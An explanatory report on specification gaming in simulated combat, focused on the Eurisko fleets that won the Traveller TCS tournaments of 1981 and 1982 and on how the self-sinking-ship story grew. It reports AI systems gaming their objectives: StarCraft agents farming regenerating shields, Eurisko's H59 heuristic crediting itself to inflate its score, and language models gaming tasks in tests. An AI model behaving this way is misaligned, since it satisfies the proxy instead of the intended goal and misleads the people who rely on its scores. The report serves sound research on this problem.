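# Specification gaming in military and simulated-combat AI: the recorded cases and their sources

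## What it means to game the rules of a simulated battle

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective or rules of a task without achieving what their author intended. Programs that search for winning behaviour in simulated battles have repeatedly produced it. The best-known story, about a program that sank its own damaged ships to win a naval simulation, goes back to Douglas Lenat's Eurisko program and a science-fiction fleet game of 1981 and 1982. Much of the interest since then is practical, because engineers now train combat software in simulators and then transfer it to real aircraft. Barto (2019) pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning* that an over-literal solution matters much less in a simulation than after deployment.

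A few terms recur in every case. The objective is the score, reward or victory condition that a program maximises. The simulator is the rules or software that determine what happens in the imagined battle. An optimiser is any process that tries many behaviours or designs and keeps those that score best. A loophole is a gap between the rules, score or simulator as written and what their author intended.

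This report takes its definition of specification gaming from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind. In one of its examples, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Many researchers call this behavior reward hacking, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two terms as equivalent. This report uses "reward hacking" only for specification gaming by a system trained on a numerical reward, because a program that designs fleets from a rulebook can game the rulebook without any such training.

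### An invented fighter

In this invented example, a designer wants a program that shoots down enemy aircraft in fights of at most 300 seconds. The fighter earns 1 point for every second it spends behind its enemy, because a pilot needs to be there to shoot, and 100 points for a kill, which ends the fight. For simplicity, suppose that the fighter gets behind its enemy at once, can stay there, and never misses. If it makes the kill after *t* seconds, it scores *t* + 100 points in total.

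| What the fighter does | Points for position | Points for the kill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots after 20 seconds | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Shoots after 200 seconds | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Never shoots | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Shoots after 299 seconds | 299 | 100 | 399 |

A fighter that never fires scores higher than one that makes a kill in the first 200 seconds. It can score higher still, 399, by trailing its enemy for nearly five minutes and shooting at the last moment, but only if it can track the time. If nothing in the program's inputs shows the time, it can only fire with some fixed chance in each second. Its kills then come, on average, no later than the halfway mark, where a kill scores 250 in total, so it does best by never firing.

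Raising the reward for a kill to 1,000 points only partly fixes the problem. A fighter that can track the time will shoot, but still in the last second, because each second of delay adds a point at no loss. The designer has to remove the gain from waiting, for example by adding points when the fighter's position improves and subtracting them when it worsens, so that holding a position earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues make the general point that "shaping" rewards, the intermediate rewards designers add to make a task easier to learn, can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Scoring changes in position is the simplest case of that form.

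The scoring is crude but plausible. At the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated dogfighting contest run by the US military research agency DARPA, the simulator rewarded a fighter only for pointing at its opponent within a narrow angle at close range. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that shaping rewards were added because a learning program might otherwise never find any reward. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) rises towards 1 as a fighter behind its enemy points more directly at it, and falls towards −1 when the enemy holds that position. A current training environment, *BVR Sim* (2026), adds up separately weighted terms for tracking geometry, missile outcomes and the final win or loss, and ends each episode when the engagement ends. Whether stalling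 raises the score under such a mixture depends on the weights.

Agents in a video game have behaved much like the invented fighter. Researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One enemy race has shields that regenerate. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to let those shields recover and then shoot them down again, instead of finishing the enemy off when they could.

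### What does not count as gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly but was not intended by the developers or users. The high-score condition excludes poor performance. A simulated fighter that loses its enemy in a turn and finishes with only 40 points has not done what its designer intended, but its low score means it has not gamed the specification.

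*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants) from the design specification (the proxy the designer wrote down) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A bad pilot falls short of the design specification, while a gaming pilot meets it without doing what the designer wants. To catch gaming, designers need a second measure that the program does not train on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the fighter, that would mean counting kills. A score that climbs while the kill count stays at zero suggests gaming.

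A surprising but legitimate tactic is harder to separate from gaming. Surprise is not a reliable test, because it depends on what the observer expected. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which some players took for an operator's mistake, and went on to win the game. Diplodocus, a Meta AI program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, once abandoned all of England, its home territory, and later recovered to a very strong position. Neither program did anything that the people who wrote the rules would have wanted to forbid. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum, but acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

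Gaming the rules is harder to identify in wargames because people play them for more than one reason. A player whose fleet wins through an oddity the rules allow has played well if the aim is to win, but the same tactic exploits a loophole if naval officers are playing to learn about real fleets.

Software can also misbehave without an optimiser. Programmers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation added kangaroos to a helicopter simulator for fun. They built the animals from the simulator's model of a Stinger missile detachment and set them to retreat when a helicopter approached, but forgot to remove the weapons, so the kangaroos opened fire. According to the account by Anne-Marie Grisogono, who headed the division, in *Australian virtual reality kanga-rues the day*, from the computer-failures forum comp.risks, nobody had set a projectile type, so the animals fired the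 default object, large multicoloured beach balls. This was an ordinary bug, because no score rewarded the kangaroos for shooting and no process had tried out alternatives. If someone had trained a helicopter program in that simulator and it had learned to win by luring opponents over a herd, the same oversight would have become a loophole.

### Where the loophole sits

A simulated battle can have loopholes in its scoring, its rules of play or its simulator's physics. The invented fighter and the StarCraft agents exploit the scoring. Their actions are legal and physically sound but earn too many points.

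The rules of play set which moves are legal and what ends the game, but a legal move can win in a way the designers did not intend. This happened in a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin, where programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that one evolved player began to claim squares enormously far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

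Physics covers the simulator's calculations of motion, force and damage. Lehman and colleagues' collection also includes Karl Sims's experiments with virtual swimming creatures, in which errors built up when the simulator calculated fast movement. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and let them swim at impossible speeds. A paper wargame has no simulator, so its printed tables serve as both rules and physics.

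The categories are not sharply separated. Dharna and colleagues use only two, a flawed reward and an insufficiently constrained environment, and call the line between them fuzzy. Which category a case belongs to often depends on how the designer fixes it. For example, the fighter's designer could change the points, or keep them and add a rule that an unfinished fight counts as a loss.

Rudner and Toner think that simulator exploits usually become obvious well before deployment, and they worry more about subtle errors in the proxy. That seems right for a robot that performs physically impossible feats. But if a missile flies slightly too far in a combat simulator, a tactic built on that error could look sensible to anyone watching.

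### Two ways to search

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population of candidates through what Lehman and colleagues describe as replication, variation and selection. The program starts with a batch of, for example, fighter controllers, flies each one in the simulator and scores it with a "fitness function", the researcher's formula for what counts as good. It copies the high scorers, changes the copies at random, discards most of the rest and repeats. If a controller that happens to wait 80 seconds before shooting scores 180 and one that shoots promptly scores 120, the one that waits leaves more offspring. The procedure never represents what a fighter is for. When Sims bred creatures for average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, he hoped for legs or a snake-like crawl but got tall, rigid towers that fell over. In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, an evolved optical system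 beat the best known designs by a factor of two and contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. Any optical engineer would have ruled that out, but nobody had written a limit on thickness into the fitness function.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single agent through its own trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, picks an action, and gets back a number (the reward) and a new situation. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links situations to actions, to raise the total reward over time. Barto calls the method "selectional", like evolution, because it generates alternatives and keeps those that evaluate well. Unlike evolution, it ties each successful action to the situation in which it worked. The agent need not start with any concept of an enemy, or of why anyone would want one shot down. It learns from the reward, and pilots'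 tacit knowledge (that an enemy left flying may kill a wingman, for instance) affects training only if somebody builds it into the reward or the simulator's behaviour.

Small technical choices can decide what such an agent learns. Designers commonly discount later rewards, so that a point one second away counts for a fraction γ of a point now. For the invented fighter, waiting one more second gains 1 point but reduces the value of the 100-point kill by 100 × (1 − γ). These amounts are equal at γ = 0.99 per second, so the fighter does better to shoot at once if γ is lower and to stall if it is higher. A designer might well have chosen γ for other reasons, such as stable training.

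Human players follow constraints that nobody wrote into the game. Dharna and colleagues observe that designers unknowingly rely on this and leave out limits that any person would respect, while an agent is bound only by the limits that somebody implemented. Better search does not solve the problem, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit of a slight error where a weaker one would have missed it and settled for something closer to the intended solution. Training on vast amounts of human writing is not enough either. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models in eight settings, from customer service to programming, and every leading model gamed its task at least some of the time in most of them.

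### What to ask of a reported case

The evidence for specification gaming in simulated combat is uneven. It includes tournament records, published experiments in research simulators, trials of air and naval combat agents, tests of language models in war games or simulated cyberattacks, and stories with no experiment behind them.

The first question about any case is whether there was a run, meaning that a program actually produced the behaviour in a simulator. A hypothetical case, like the fighter above, can show that a scoring rule could be exploited, but not that any optimiser has exploited it or how often one would.

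It also matters who recorded the case, and how soon. Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes from the researchers involved because word of mouth had been losing and distorting them. In the version of the kangaroo story that spread online in 1999, for example, the beach balls had become Stinger missiles, and the mishap took place in front of visiting American pilots, who were never there. Snopes' *Shoot Me Kangaroo Down, Sport* still rates the story "True" because the gist holds, and then lists the embellishments.

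Other people with the code, scoring rule and simulator can also rerun an experiment to see whether the exploit recurs or was a fluke of one training run. A tournament happens only once, but if its rulebook survives, a reader may still be able to check whether the winning trick was legal and whether it would have given an advantage.

It also matters whose intention the behaviour defeated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' test refers to "developers or users", but in a wargame there may also be rule-writers, organisers and opponents, who need not want the same thing. Lenat wanted to win a tournament and did, so if his program gamed anything, it defeated the intention of the people who wrote the rules.

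## The Eurisko fleets of 1981 and 1982

Trillion Credit Squadron (TCS) is a fleet-design contest within Traveller, a science-fiction game from the American publisher Game Designers' Workshop. Each player spends an imaginary budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of warships, then fights other players' fleets under the published rules. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, won the TCS tournaments at the Origins games convention in July 1981 and July 1982 with fleets he had worked out with his program Eurisko. Lenat gives the fullest account in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program.

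Lenat wrote Eurisko to discover new concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in whatever subject he gave it, and he had no particular interest in space warfare. He also tried the program on elementary mathematics, Lisp programming and chip design. TCS suited him because people had barely explored it, a computer could simulate it, and it was far too big to search by brute force. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that Lenat had never played Traveller before the 1981 tournament and did not think he had even watched a game.

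### The contest

Once combat begins, a TCS player decides only which ships fight in the front line, which wait in reserve, and what each ship fires at. Lenat considered most of the battles tactically trivial, because the designs of the two fleets decided the result.

The rules for designing a fleet ran to more than a hundred pages of costs, limits and trade-offs. A player first designed individual ships, weighing armour against agility and fuel against weapons, and then combined up to 100 of them into a fleet. Each ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which gives something like 10^50 possible designs for a single ship.

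The fleet also had to meet some minimum standards. The player collins355 posted the winning fleet list in a Traveller forum thread, *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, where another player quoted the 1981 requirements. The squadron could have no more than 200 pilots. It had to be able to "jump" (travel faster than light) a distance of 3, and every craft had to accelerate at 1 G. Ships with at least 10% of the fleet's fuel capacity had to be able to refuel by skimming gas from a giant planet.

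Each Origins tournament had six single-elimination rounds. Lenat wrote that the 1981 win made Eurisko the top-ranking player in the United States, which overstated the result. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's notes on the episode, lists two other TCS tournaments that year, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, with different winners and no play-off.

### How Eurisko searched

Lenat began by typing in 146 concepts, which together gave the program the rules of play and the limits on design. They ranged from general ideas such as Game and Weapon to specific ones such as MesonGunDamage. Each concept was a record with labelled slots. The record for the energy gun pointed to a table of its chances of hitting at short range (it could not hit at all at long range). It also had a slot called Worth, which rated how useful the weapon was on a ship from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's Worth started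 at 500 and fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to be immune to energy guns. From then on, almost every design had that armour.

Eurisko also derived a general rule from the energy gun's failure, that a fleet should not carry too many of any weapon that cannot hit at all at one range. Lenat thought the rule was good but that the program had reached it by mistake, because armour, not range, had made the guns useless.

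The program repeatedly designed fleets, simulated a battle between two of them, and listed the differences between the winner and the loser. From those differences it proposed several general rules, each enough on its own to favour the winning design, and checked them against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and ran battles between those. If fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, the program kept all the rules involved but lowered their worth, then tried a very different fleet.

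This process resembles the evolutionary algorithms described earlier, except that Eurisko extracted rules from past battles and used them to guide its later changes. Lenat called it "heuristically-guided evolution".

A simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, even though the program could stop one early by projecting a winner if one side's advantage kept growing, or a draw if the balance of strength stayed the same for several rounds. Johnson says about 10,000 battles went into designing the 1981 fleet. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of machine time by 1982. That would average just under eight minutes each over 10,000 battles, so the two figures are at least compatible.

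Eurisko ran all night on one or more Xerox workstations, and every morning Lenat went through the results. He deleted heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded the ones he understood and liked.

Eurisko's simulated battles followed the same rules as the tournament. As long as Lenat had entered those rules correctly, a trick that worked in his office would also work at the convention, whereas Karl Sims's swimming creatures would have failed in real water.

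### From twenty ships to ninety-six

Lenat started the program with a sensible fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge "spinal" gun. The game's designers had also concluded that the best fleet was about 20 very large ships. They had used a detailed model based on linear programming, a method that finds the best mix of purchases when costs and benefits are proportional to the quantities bought. Most of the human entrants brought similar fleets.

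At first Eurisko varied the number, size and weapons of the ships at random, and simulated only the fleets that followed the rules. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Agility fell as armour increased, and large numbers of small missile weapons replaced the big guns. The program condensed much of this into a heuristic that Lenat calls "nearly extreme", which says to go nearly, but not quite, to the limit in almost all TCS design situations. The final fleet had 96 of a possible 100 ships, and its main class had an agility of 2, slightly above the minimum.

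In *HG Starships*, a 1995 discussion among players, Munn, Clark and others established that a Traveller magazine printed the whole fleet in 1981. The roles in this table combine Lenat's description with the players' reading of the ship codes.

| Class | Number | Tons each | Agility | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | Heavily armoured missile ship, the main battle line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | Armed fuel tender |
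| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | Carries a large meson gun for killing big ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | Carries a particle accelerator for killing small, agile ships |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | "Lifeboat" that is almost impossible to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | Fighter |

The main battle line consisted of hollowed-out asteroids, which are cheap to build. Even so, the listed prices add up to about 1.23 trillion credits, so the game presumably discounted ships built in quantity.

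Some of the tonnages may help explain why a linear model missed this kind of fleet. A player in collins355's thread notes that ships above the 10,000-to-20,000-ton size band are easier to hit, and the two heaviest classes weigh 19,980 and 19,600 tons. A linear model smooths out sudden thresholds like this one, so it misses the advantage of a design that stops just below them.

### A typical battle

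Lenat gives the number of ships left on each side as the most common kind of battle went on.

| | Conventional fleet | Eurisko's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 |
| After the first exchange of fire | 15 | 81 |
| After the second | 11 | 70 |
| After the fourth | 1 | 46 |

A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship. This account matches Johnson's report that, over four rounds of fire in the first tournament battle, the opponent sank 50 of Eurisko's ships and lost 19 of its own.

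The conventional fleet was far deadlier per ship. In the first exchange, each of its ships sank an average of about three-quarters of a ship, while each of Lenat's sank about a twentieth. But having more ships gives a fleet more guns and makes each loss a smaller share of its strength. Lanchester's square law, a standard model of combat between forces that can all fire at each other, therefore calculates a side's strength as its kill rate per ship multiplied by the square of its number of ships. At the first exchange's rates, Eurisko's fleet scores 5/96 × 96² = 480 and the conventional fleet 15/20 × 20² = 300. The conventional side would have needed about 25 ships to match that.

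The same rates predict the second exchange almost exactly. By the end of the fourth exchange they predict 4 ships against 56, but Lenat reports 1 against 46, so both sides lost ships faster as the battle went on. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a thread on another Traveller forum, Pete also credits Lanchester's law for the win. He thinks the core of the 1981 fleet followed both the letter and the spirit of the rules.

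He has a point. Nothing suggests that the rule-writers would have wanted to forbid a swarm of cheap armoured ships if they had thought of it, though it may look strange. The runner-up in 1981 brought a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one other entrant came up with the idea without Eurisko. Of the earlier examples, the swarm by itself looks more like AlphaGo's Move 37 than the flipped Lego block. The case for calling the fleet an exploit depends on the finer details of its design.

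### The loopholes of 1981

Eurisko discovered by accident that a ship could be too small and agile to hit. In one simulated battle, a bad fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which the nearly victorious enemy failed to hit round after round. The program made it a design rule to include one such ship, and a more general rule led it to search for something that could destroy a lifeboat. It eventually found a ship with no armour, very slow engines, the largest possible guidance computer and one enormous accelerator weapon. The weapon was easy to aim but its fire glanced off armoured hulls, so the ship was nearly useless except against lifeboats, and none of the other entrants had brought any.

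The lifeboat could not be hit but had almost no weapons, so by itself it could at best prevent a defeat. The repair rules made it much more valuable. If a battle was going badly, Lenat could leave only the lifeboat in the front line, withdraw and repair the rest of the fleet, and start the battle again. If it was going well, he could let it run to the end. Suppose that two evenly matched fleets each have a 50% chance of gaining the advantage in a fresh battle. Only the side with the lifeboat can restart every battle that turns against it, and the chance that five in a row do so is 1 in 32.

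Nobody at the tournament saw this happen. Lenat explained the procedure to his opponent in the final, who had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one. The opponent made a few calculations and surrendered. Pete thinks a lawyer could defend the tactic under the rules in force that day, but a referee should ideally have disallowed it and made the two fleets fight.

*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), a companion paper, describes a rule that a certain fraction of the fleet's tonnage had to stay away from the battle as fuel tenders. Most players would treat that tonnage as lost fighting strength. One of Eurisko's heuristics suggests using the same thing in two roles at once. In arithmetic it turns *x* + *y* into *x* + *x*, which is doubling, and in fleet design it led to tenders that were also warships. Whenever a front-line ship took moderate damage, it traded places with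 a fresh tender from the rear. The rules explicitly allowed the swap, but players had used it only in desperation, near the end of a stalemate.

In the fleet list, only the Garter and Queller classes have the streamlined hulls needed to skim fuel from a planet. The Garters hold about 6% of the fleet's internal fuel and the Quellers about 7%, so the fleet seems to pass the 10% test only because its lifeboat-killers also counted as tankers. The printed rule, as the players quote it, contains nothing about keeping tenders out of the battle. This is one of several points on which Lenat's account is open to doubt.

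Most of the ships had a single laser among about 50 weapon batteries. Lenat says that it was there only to absorb damage, which worked because of a "somewhat unrealistic" scheme for deciding what a hit destroys. Hans Rancke-Madsen, one of the players in Munn and colleagues' discussion, gives the likely explanation. Under the unmodified rules, the defender chose which system in a category a hit knocked out, so a captain whose ship took a weapons hit could give up the useless laser and keep the missiles.

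**The crew rule.** A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the largest power of ten below its current number. A crew of 370 fell to 100, and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first crew hit left 100, one more than the ship needed, and it fought on as if nothing had happened. With a crew of exactly 99, the same hit would have left 10. The protection worked only once, because a second hit would take the crew from 100 to 10, but it cost only two extra people. (The published list gives the main class a crew of 131, so Lenat may have had another design in mind.)

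The heuristic behind the armed tenders also suggested a fighter that could serve as its own carrier. Each fighter carried just enough transport and launch equipment to reach the battle, then jettisoned it. Lenat says Eurisko found this design more or less by accident and did not properly rate its importance.

The larger ships did something similar with fuel. A jump of distance 3 uses fuel equal to about 30% of a ship's tonnage, or 3,330 tons for an 11,100-ton ship. The Eurisko class carried only 555 tons inside the hull and made the jump on 5,550 tons in external drop tanks. This left far more of the hull free for armour and weapons, but the ships could not leave again. Kenneth Hagler, another player in Munn and colleagues' discussion, observed that an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw, and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of power.

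Players still disagree about whether this was fair. One participant in Pete's thread argues that the fleet should never have qualified because it broke the spirit of the jump requirement, if not the letter. Another replies that the rules required only the ability to arrive, and that an organiser who wants more should say so in advance.

The tournament restored each winner's fleet after every battle, so losing 50 ships in the first round made no difference in the second. In a campaign, the 46 survivors would have had to fight the next battle alone. By the Lanchester arithmetic above, their strength would have been only 5/96 × 46², or about 110, against 300 for a fresh conventional fleet, and they would have lost. In *What is a Safari Ship?*, a forum thread on Traveller ship design, one player suggests a tournament in which the surviving ships have to jump to the next system for each new battle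 and leave stragglers behind. Drop tanks would then look much less attractive, and Eurisko would have produced a very different fleet.

Restoring the fleets was a convenience of the tournament, not something Eurisko discovered. But this practice set the real objective, which was to be the last fleet standing in a series of unconnected battles, and both the swarm and the drop tanks depended on it.

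After Lenat's first battle, the other players could see what they were facing. His second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot, and later opponents gave up in the first or second round of combat. Most battles at the tournament took two to four hours, but most of Lenat's ended in minutes.

### New rules and a new fleet in 1982

Game Designers' Workshop responded by closing the loopholes one at a time. The new rules banned repairing damaged ships during a battle, which made the lifeboat almost worthless. They also outlawed the fighters that carried themselves to the battle and slowed the exchange of damaged ships for tenders. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers did not announce the final rules until about a week before the tournament. He said that would not have been enough time in 1981 for the program to settle on a winning design.

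By 1982 many of Eurisko's specific designs were illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. The "nearly extreme" rule, for instance, quickly produced a ship with massive firepower and practically no defence. Most of the ships in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour, almost the reverse of the slow, heavily armoured fleet of the year before. They also had no large weapons, although the new rules had made those much cheaper. Experienced players jeered at the lack of big guns, as they had in 1981. In the final, the opponent resigned without firing when faced with the heavily armed, defenceless ships.

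Much less evidence survives for the second fleet than for the first. Neither Hobby Pages nor Pete could find a list of its ships, so nobody can check its design against the rules, as they can for the 1981 fleet. Lenat's papers give only a sketch. He says the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed, and that in one of them a damaged ship sank itself to preserve the fleet's agility.

The organisers patched the rules one exploit at a time, which left them a year behind. They could have asked Lenat to run the new rules through Eurisko before the tournament and tell them what it found. When a player quoted in *Eurisko and TCS* asked Loren Wiseman of Game Designers' Workshop why they had not consulted Lenat, Wiseman answered that they hadn't thought to ask.

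In his 1983 paper, Lenat anticipated a third tournament, for which the organisers planned to ban drop tanks. He did not take part. He told Johnson that the organisers had basically asked him to stay away and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

### Loopholes or insights, and whose?

Lenat never presented the fleets as a contribution to naval strategy. He wrote that Eurisko had found anomalies, chance interactions among rules and "unrealistic loopholes" that the game's designers had not foreseen, and that little of what it found might apply to real ships. This did not trouble him, because he wanted to win the tournament. He had even counted on the rules being unrealistic. Any hundred-page model of the world is unrealistic in places, and most human fleet designers would never look at those places because they were applying rules that hold in real life. Eurisko had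 no common sense, so it had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

Marc Miller, Traveller's designer, reached a similar conclusion. The same forum thread quotes him second-hand as saying that Lenat had treated the game as a closed, finite system. In Miller's view, the program lacked the unspoken social and cultural context that people bring with them.

The program's share of this work is harder to determine. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. He recognised the rest, and each morning he removed faulty rules that would otherwise have wasted enormous amounts of time. The percentages are only an impression, since he reports no run without this culling. Lenat was also part of the optimiser,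 because night after night he rewarded the heuristics he liked.

It is also unclear whether the search needed a program as elaborate as Eurisko. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the win may reveal more about TCS than about Eurisko. If fleet composition settles most battles, almost any method that simulates enough of them might find a winning fleet. The post proposes testing this with ordinary machine learning and genetic programming. If those methods failed, that would be evidence that Eurisko was special. The simpler explanation would be more worrying for the study of specification gaming, because it would mean that any persistent search could exploit a rulebook like this.

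### The heuristic that took the credit

The tournament exploits served Lenat's purpose, but another of Eurisko's discoveries defeated it. The program assigned a worth to its own heuristics, as it did to weapons, and recorded which heuristic had created each new concept. H59, one of the first heuristics it synthesised, quickly rose to a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see what made it so good. When they monitored it, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

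This is a clear case of specification gaming. Worth was meant to measure how useful a heuristic was, but H59 raised its own Worth without discovering anything. It exploited a score that Lenat had written himself, rather than rules written by a wargame designer.

He found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

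## Did the program sink its own damaged ships? What the sources say

Lenat explained how H59 cheated, but he wrote only one sentence about the ship that sank itself, the exploit most people now associate with Eurisko.

The sentence appears in Lenat's 1983 paper *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, which covers how general rules of thumb lead to discoveries. Just after describing the slower exchange of damaged warships for tenders, he gives an example of the loopholes that the 1982 rules created: "a ship which, when damaged, fired on (and sunk) itself" so that it would not lower the whole fleet's agility. The next paragraph is about chip design.

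Most retellings contain more than this. Lenat writes about a single ship, not a policy of sinking every ship that took damage. He does not claim that his 1982 fleet included such a ship, that one sank itself at the tournament, or that the trick contributed to the win. He also does not explain how Eurisko found it.

There is some reason to think the sentence is based on an actual run of the program. Lenat says the paper's technical examples are "taken from the actual behaviors of the AM and EURISKO programs" (AM, Eurisko's predecessor, worked on mathematics). If that includes passing remarks, Eurisko did produce the behaviour in a simulated battle. But a few lines earlier he writes that a heuristic "caused us to consider" using warships as tenders, and the word "us" makes it hard to tell how much the program did.

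That heuristic, R7, may explain where the idea came from. It turns an interesting function *f*(*a*, *b*) into *f*(*a*, *a*), so that the same thing fills both roles. "Ship *a* fires on ship *b*" is a function of two ships, and if both are the same ship, it fires on itself. Lenat does not make this connection, and he may have added the sentence only because it concerned the same set of rule changes. Still, R7 is the sort of rule that would lead a program to try a move no human player would think of.

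### Why a fleet might gain by losing a ship

Lenat's explanation makes sense only if one damaged ship can lower the agility of the whole fleet, but he does not give the formula for fleet agility. Traveller players who repeat the story usually describe it as shooting your own slowest boat, which suggests that a fleet was as agile as its least agile ship. Under that rule, if a fleet had 60 ships of agility 6 and damage reduced one of them to 2, the fleet's agility would fall to 2, and sinking the damaged ship would restore it to 6.

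| | Ships | Fleet agility if the lowest ship sets it | Fleet agility if it is an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| After the damage | 60 | 2 | 5.93 |
| After the damaged ship sinks | 59 | 6 | 6 |

Under the first rule, one crippled ship lowers the fleet's agility by four points, and sinking it restores all four. Under an averaging rule, sinking it would gain only 0.07 of a point, too little to justify losing a warship.

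The more damaged ships a fleet has, the more strength it loses by sinking them. By Lanchester's square law, a fleet that drops from 60 ships to 59 keeps (59/60)², or 96.7%, of its strength, even if the lost ship could still fight as well as the others. Sinking that ship would therefore be worthwhile if the lower agility from keeping it would let the enemy destroy ships more than about 3.4% faster. With ten damaged ships, the fleet would keep only (50/60)², or 69%, of its strength, and the enemy would have to destroy ships 44% faster to justify the loss. The fleet would also have to sink all ten, because a single survivor of agility 2 would hold the whole fleet at 2. So the trick works best early in a battle, when only one or two ships are damaged, and a program that sank every damaged ship until the end would probably do badly.

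A rule change may also explain why a player would sink a damaged ship rather than withdraw it. In 1981 the ship could change places at once with a fresh tender, but the 1982 rules slowed that exchange. If only the ships in the front line counted towards fleet agility, a damaged ship that could not leave immediately would have been a new problem, and sinking it would have been a quick solution. This is conjecture, since Lenat only sketches the rules. But it fits his claim that the changes themselves created the loophole, and it would explain why he mentions the self-sinking ship immediately after the slower exchange.

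Sinking its own damaged ships would have been nearly useless to the 1981 fleet. Its main class had an agility of only 2, and its Cisors, Quellers and Bees had 0. If fleet agility was that of the least agile ship, it was 0 before any ship was damaged. If only the main battle line counted, a damaged ship could have reduced fleet agility by two points at most.

Most of the 1982 ships, by contrast, were very fast. Players in a Traveller forum thread, *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, give a likely reason. The organisers raised the permitted technology level by one each year, from 12 in 1981 to 13 in 1982, and power was much cheaper at level 13. Agility depends on power, so players could now afford a fast fleet. One slow ship would have been a much greater handicap to such a fleet.

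### How the story grew

The early popular accounts left out the self-sinking ship. Johnson, who interviewed Lenat for his 1984 article, described the slow, armoured fleet of 1981, the new rules and the second win, but no ship that fired on itself. K. Eric Drexler also retold the two victories without mentioning one in *Engines of Creation*, his 1986 book on nanotechnology. Some of the game's players learned of the episode from Drexler's book. The first contributor to *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a mailing-list discussion by DaMommio, Pugliese and colleagues, says he came across it while reading the book to learn about nanotechnology.

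The journalist Malcolm Gladwell brought the story to a much larger audience in 2009, in a *New Yorker* article about how underdogs win. He had talked to Lenat, who called some of Eurisko's solutions "socially horrifying". Gladwell's two examples were sending a thousand defenceless, immobile ships into battle and sinking your own ships "the moment they get damaged". He places the sinking in the second tournament, when fleet agility had begun to count, and says it raised the fleet's agility again. The year and the motive agree with Lenat's 1983 sentence, but Lenat described sinking a single ship, not every ship that took damage.

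Lenat's description of the first fleet differs much more from the early accounts. In the article, he recalls a huge number of small boats with "powerful weapons but absolutely no defense and no mobility". A reader called jonoff, posting on a programmers' forum, compared this with Johnson's slow, heavily armoured ships and concluded that either Lenat had forgotten the winning strategy or the older article was wrong.

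The published fleet list settles that question in Johnson's favour. The Traveller player Spinward Flow gives the main class's armour as factor J, on a scale where the Garter class had only B. A thousand ships would have been ten times the maximum the rules allowed, and immobile ships would have broken the 1981 rule that every craft be able to accelerate at 1 G.

The 2009 version is probably a blend of the two years. The 1981 fleet was slow and the 1982 fleet had no armour, so a man recalling both more than 25 years later could easily describe ships that had neither speed nor protection. Hobby Pages notes that people talking casually about the episode often confuse the two fleets.

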